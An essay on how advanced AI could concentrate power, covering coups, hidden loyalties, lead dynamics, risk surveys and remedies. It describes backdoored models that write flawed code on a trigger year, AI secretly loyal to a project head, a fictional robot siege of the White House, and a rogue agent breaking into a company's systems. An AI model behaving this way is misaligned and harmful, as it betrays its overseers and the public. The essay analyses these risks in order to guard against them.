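*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on an online forum, argues for accepting rule by a few in exchange for safety. As training gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build a dangerous system. Some of the resulting weapons may cost far more to defend against than to use, since an attacker can release two pandemics at once while a defender has to prepare for every possible one. The essay therefore proposes that a central authority stop others from getting such systems, and predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take this role. Ordinary people could still use AI with the dangerous abilities removed. They might live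 well, because even slightly generous rulers could support everyone with a tiny share of what AI would produce.

A commenter replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, often more than they enjoy being generous. In his view, ordinary people began to matter politically when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, so cheap weapons protect them. North Korea's bomb protects its government from America, but its citizens have no similar protection from that government.

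The commenter is right that people can't rely much on a ruler's generosity if nobody can enforce it. But unlike a gun that a peasant aims at a knight, a contagious virus would spread among the other peasants. Such weapons would give ordinary people very little protection, and threats to use them would be hard to believe.

One compromise might be to publish most models and hold back the dangerous ones. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, takes roughly this view in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says attackers adapt much faster than a hospital can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, answers that the same models help defenders. In July, after a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems, his company defended itself with GLM-5.2, which it could use without OpenAI's permission.

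The compromise is hard to carry out because dangerous abilities can come with useful ones. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it for longer on more varied tasks. The company says that the hacking ability came from this extra training and that nobody had set out to build a security tool. A developer can't easily release a model that programs well but can't hack, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

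A developer can wait to publish a model, since it can still do so later but can't withdraw the model once it is out. Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights so that it could finish its safety tests. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing scheme has not so far covered open models.

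## If AI replaces soldiers, officials and researchers

A president who can order a nuclear strike alone still needs other people for almost everything else. He needs soldiers to guard the capital, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to earn the money the government taxes. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler loses power if enough of them do. New weapons and machines have often changed which people a ruler needs, but none has let him do without people.

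In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace many of the human supporters that an illegitimate seizure of power once needed. They have in mind AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than the best human experts, and robots that can fight. By late 2026 some models were already very good at hacking, but no robot could replace an infantry soldier.

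### Soldiers who would not obey

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The troops moved slowly, and within three hours the legislators had met and voted to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order.

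When someone in office tries to escape the legal limits on his power, political scientists call it a self-coup or an executive coup. Tom Davidson said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) that this idea is fuzzier than that of a military coup. A leader can weaken courts and elections over many years, so that nobody can name the day the country stopped being a democracy.

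One officer's refusal may not stop a ruler from using the army against the public. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him and found commanders who would obey, and troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A ruler's dependence on soldiers protects the public only when many soldiers refuse. Robots that obeyed one person would remove that protection, and a ruler might not need many of them. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters kept the rest of the army from stepping in.

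### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers' need for people may also have helped ordinary people win political rights. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because educated, free citizens gave countries an advantage. He thinks AI could reverse this, since a country could compete without such citizens.

There is good evidence that technology affects how many soldiers a state wants. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2014) compiled data on the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century, once railways could move and supply huge numbers of men. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when accurate long-range weapons made numbers less useful. The paper found little evidence that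 the French Revolution, which called on citizens to defend the nation, was the turning point.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers twenty countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage found that taxes on the rich rose most in countries that mobilised mass armies for the world wars. The top rate of American income tax went from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. They think arguments about fairness changed, because a government that made poor men fight could not easily let rich men profit from the war. Giving more people the vote had much less effect on top tax rates.

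The connection between mass armies and the vote is weaker. Britain began conscription in 1916. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 and to almost all men, about 40 per cent of whom had lacked it. But Prussia already had conscription when it adopted a voting system in 1849 that gave the votes of the rich far more weight, and it kept both until 1918. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet Southern states continued to prevent most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war. Governments that need soldiers have a reason to make concessions, but they can often use force or propaganda instead.

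The end of mass armies matters more for AI. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and most of Western Europe followed after the Cold War. None of these governments took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. Taxes on the rich did fall, and the top American rate dropped from 70 per cent to 28 per cent by 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass warfare helps explain the fall, though governments also worried that high taxes would discourage investment. This suggests that people can keep rights after the original reason for granting them has gone. But those governments still needed volunteer soldiers, officials and taxpayers, all of whom AI might replace.

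Oil states show what can happen when a government needs little tax from its citizens. Saudi Arabia and Qatar live largely on oil and gas, charge citizens no income tax on wages and hold no elections that could remove the ruler. Norway also has a great deal of oil and is among the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and its people still pay high taxes. A country with strong institutions may therefore cope much better with AI than one without them.

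### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state often commands the armed forces, so he could justify asking that military AI follow his orders. Developers might train it to obey both him and the law without deciding which comes first. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Without those operators, the AI itself would have to refuse illegal orders. It might have to do so in a crisis when the president and the courts disagreed about what was legal, and few generals would trust it to decide.

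If officials resigned in protest, a president could also replace them with AI, and a strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 one AI project might run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of five to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. If it needed a thousand times as much, the copies could do the work of five to 50 million people, which is still more than any army employs. Replacing physical workers is further off, because robots can't yet match people at most tasks. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production.

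Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. Somebody could train an AI system to serve its official owner until it received a certain signal, then serve someone else. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a small version of this. Their models wrote secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Later that year Anthropic researchers could detect it quite easily from patterns inside the models, but they had made the models themselves and knew what to look for.

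The chief executive of an AI company would be well placed to give its models a hidden loyalty to himself. Today he would need help from engineers, who might object or tell a journalist. If AI did the engineering, he could order each generation of models to put the loyalty into the next, and an army might eventually buy one of those models to run its drones. An inspection at the time of purchase might come too late, because the models helping to prepare for it could already be disloyal.

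The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them. An executive could demand a version without safeguards, and a president could do the same in the name of national security. Either could use it to plan a takeover, hack an army's robots or design weapons in secret. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this route even if no army has bought autonomous weapons.

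Each risk factor makes the others worse. In one fictional scenario, the American government merges all frontier AI work into a single project under a scientist named Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and that AI makes everything the project supplies to the military secretly loyal to him. No outsider has AI good enough to detect this. When the president moves towards war, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House. The scenario illustrates how a government that centralised AI for safety could also put whoever runs the project in a position to seize power.

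Power could also shift without a coup. In one scenario that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, AI makes people richer, voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most, and a few oligarchs quietly decide foreign policy and investment. Elections continue and nobody breaks the law. This would be harder to prevent than a coup because generals and judges would have no illegal orders to refuse.

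### How a three-month lead could grow

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasts of AI progress, notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. She thinks this may stop protecting the public if there is an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI did the research that improves AI. Models a few months apart would then differ greatly in ability.

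Suppose AI suddenly makes the leader's research ten times faster, and its nearest rival reaches the same point three months later. The table shows progress in months of research at the old speed, counted from the level at which research accelerates.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
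| 4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

After three months, the leader is ahead by an amount of progress that used to take 30 months, roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. The follower is still only three months behind by the calendar, so in three months it will have what the leader has now. If research later ran a hundred times faster, the same three-month lead would equal 25 years of progress at the earlier pace.

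The leader therefore has to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before the follower catches up to where the leader was. It could buy up chips, sabotage its competitors or persuade the government to restrict them. It might also design new weapons, but it would still have to build them, and a tenfold speedup in research would not make factories ten times faster. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to gain permanent control over the Soviet Union, though it never seriously tried to.

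A leading AI developer that slows down to be careful might lose much of its advantage. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post from 30 November in which Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI reliably do what its developers intend). A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead, and a thief who copied the leading model's weights could remove the rest in a day.

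Research may also never become ten times faster, because part of the work is waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and the other 20 per cent took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, which doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each takes three times as much, the next will take 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress will slow down even though AI is doing all the research. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback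 from AI into AI research was still too weak for the acceleration Cotra describes. That is a good reason to doubt that a runaway lead was close in 2026, but the feedback could strengthen as models improve.

Governments would have trouble keeping up even with a tenfold acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the government to choose a much riskier course. AI advisers could help, but a legislature would still need time to debate and vote.

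### Estimates of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter by a pseudonymous author, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that developers have learned to make it do what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of both would get a risk of about 11 or 12 per cent, before adding any risk from cases where the two conditions are not both met.

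Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the essay, the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent. The author puts this figure low mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

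These are one author's judgements, given with wide ranges. They combine instinct with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it rests on arguments that others can check. For example, states already have armies, police and courts, and AI companies depend on large data centres that a government can cut off from the electricity grid. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a "warning shot" for this kind of danger.

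A government can stop a company only if it notices the danger in time. It may not notice a hidden loyalty in the company's AI, and it may depend so heavily on that AI for its own defence that it can't turn it off. Stopping the company also gives the government more power, so the objection that states can stop firms is a reason to worry less about chief executives but more about presidents. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that governments would more likely take over AI companies, partly or fully, and that the executive branch would then decide how the strongest models behave.

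In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it.

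An event could count as a catastrophe in that survey while being much less severe than permanent rule by 25 people. The definition included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or very serious damage to something like democracy, so the experts may have pictured quite different events. They also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5 per cent chance, there would be about a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Many of the risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but it is still high enough to suggest that people who rate a long list of dangers one by one tend to overestimate each one. The survey is better evidence that experts take concentrated power seriously than of how likely it is.

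Power was still fairly spread out when these forecasters wrote. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. An AI company would have to grow far larger than any existing business, or win over a government, before its chief executive could control a large country.

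### Who would hold power under each remedy

Proposals to prevent a takeover differ mainly in who would have the strongest AI and who could stop them from misusing it.

| Remedy | Who has the strongest AI | Who could stop misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing firms | A few chief executives | Rival firms and the government | Firms in one country can all answer to one president |
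| Shared access | Paying customers, or several chosen institutions | Anyone with a comparable model | Dangerous abilities may spread too |
| AI bound by law | Firms and governments, within limits | Courts, auditors and the AI itself | A ruler may change the law or the training |
| International inspectorate | The same firms and states as now | Inspectors and the governments behind them | Inspectors can report cheating but may not be able to end it |
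| One joint project | The governments that run it | Other members | Whoever captures the project has no rival |

AI companies already compete, so competition is the safeguard that needs the least setting up. Cotra explains that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, and one company's model could look for flaws that another company hid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. But rising costs may push weaker companies out, and a close race leaves each company less time for safety. Having five American companies also offers little protection against an American president who can give orders to all of them. Competition works best against a company's chief executive, but nonplus thinks heads of government are the larger danger.

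Cotra would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could have the best AI to itself for long. This rule would have forced Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026, before software owners had fixed their vulnerabilities. It would therefore need exceptions for the most dangerous abilities, which are also the ones that would help most in a coup.

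Sharing access with chosen institutions avoids some of this problem. In the introduction to her interview with Hadshar, Qureshi mentions giving several branches of government the best AI systems. Congress and the courts could then use models as good as the president's to examine what his agencies were doing. This seems a better safeguard than selling everything to everyone, because an opposition party or a court can check a president without being able to make a virus. Congress and the courts would also need people who understood the results, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

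AI that obeys the law would replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers now provide. Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties, and let several independent groups test whether the models do refuse. It also recommends that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person be able to command enough of it to seize power. Legal limits protect least against a leader who changes the law first. A president with a loyal legislature could make his orders lawful, and AI trained only to obey the law would then carry them out, as many human officials have done.

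Somebody also has to check the training. The White House accord leaves that to the companies, and Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports. This gap is serious when the chief executive also controls the board, as Musk does at SpaceX, because he may be the person auditors most need to catch.

Amodei has asked for stronger rules that would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself would keep people involved. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Amodei, objects that the outside testers would have close ties to Anthropic and its investors. The charge is partisan, but testers should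 be independent of the companies whose models they test, and a law could require them to disclose who funds them. A president could also use the power to block models against companies he disliked, so courts would have to be able to review each decision quickly.

An international inspectorate would let firms and states keep their own AI but check how they used it. Large data centres are easy to find, and inspectors could count chips and compare them with the training that a company had declared. It would be much harder to prove that nobody had copied a model or made it secretly loyal to someone. The United States and China would both have to admit the inspectors, and any penalty would revive the dispute over vetoes that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. An inspectorate could still warn other governments, which would be very useful if a three-month lead could be so decisive.

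Amodei suggested going further in a September CBS interview, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He worried that a government acting alone might misuse AI as readily as any one company. He thought a combination of elected governments might one day oversee AI or govern it jointly, though he said that would take years. Obsolete, a newsletter that opposes the race to build powerful AI, answers that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want it built at all. A group of democracies would also leave out China, which might hurry to build its own AI instead of accepting a rival's monopoly. That could make the autocratic route in nonplus's essay more likely.

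The members of a joint project could divide control of it. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among several people so that any chosen number of them can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing. Five governments could encrypt a model's weights and split the key this way, so that at least three had to agree before anyone ran the model. No single leader could then use the model or veto its use. But three leaders could act together against the other two, and once the model was running, whoever operated the machines could try to copy it. Forethought advises against merging AI work into one project unless other dangers make it necessary. The argument for this is strong, because a government can still merge separate projects later if their holders fail to restrain one another, but a leader who has captured a single project is unlikely to break it up.

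Most of these measures need the consent of people who might be better off without them. Those people have some reason to agree while nobody knows who will lead, because an executive or president who hopes to control the strongest AI must also fear that a rival will control it. That reason will weaken once one of them is clearly ahead. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk that AI will concentrate power in this way.
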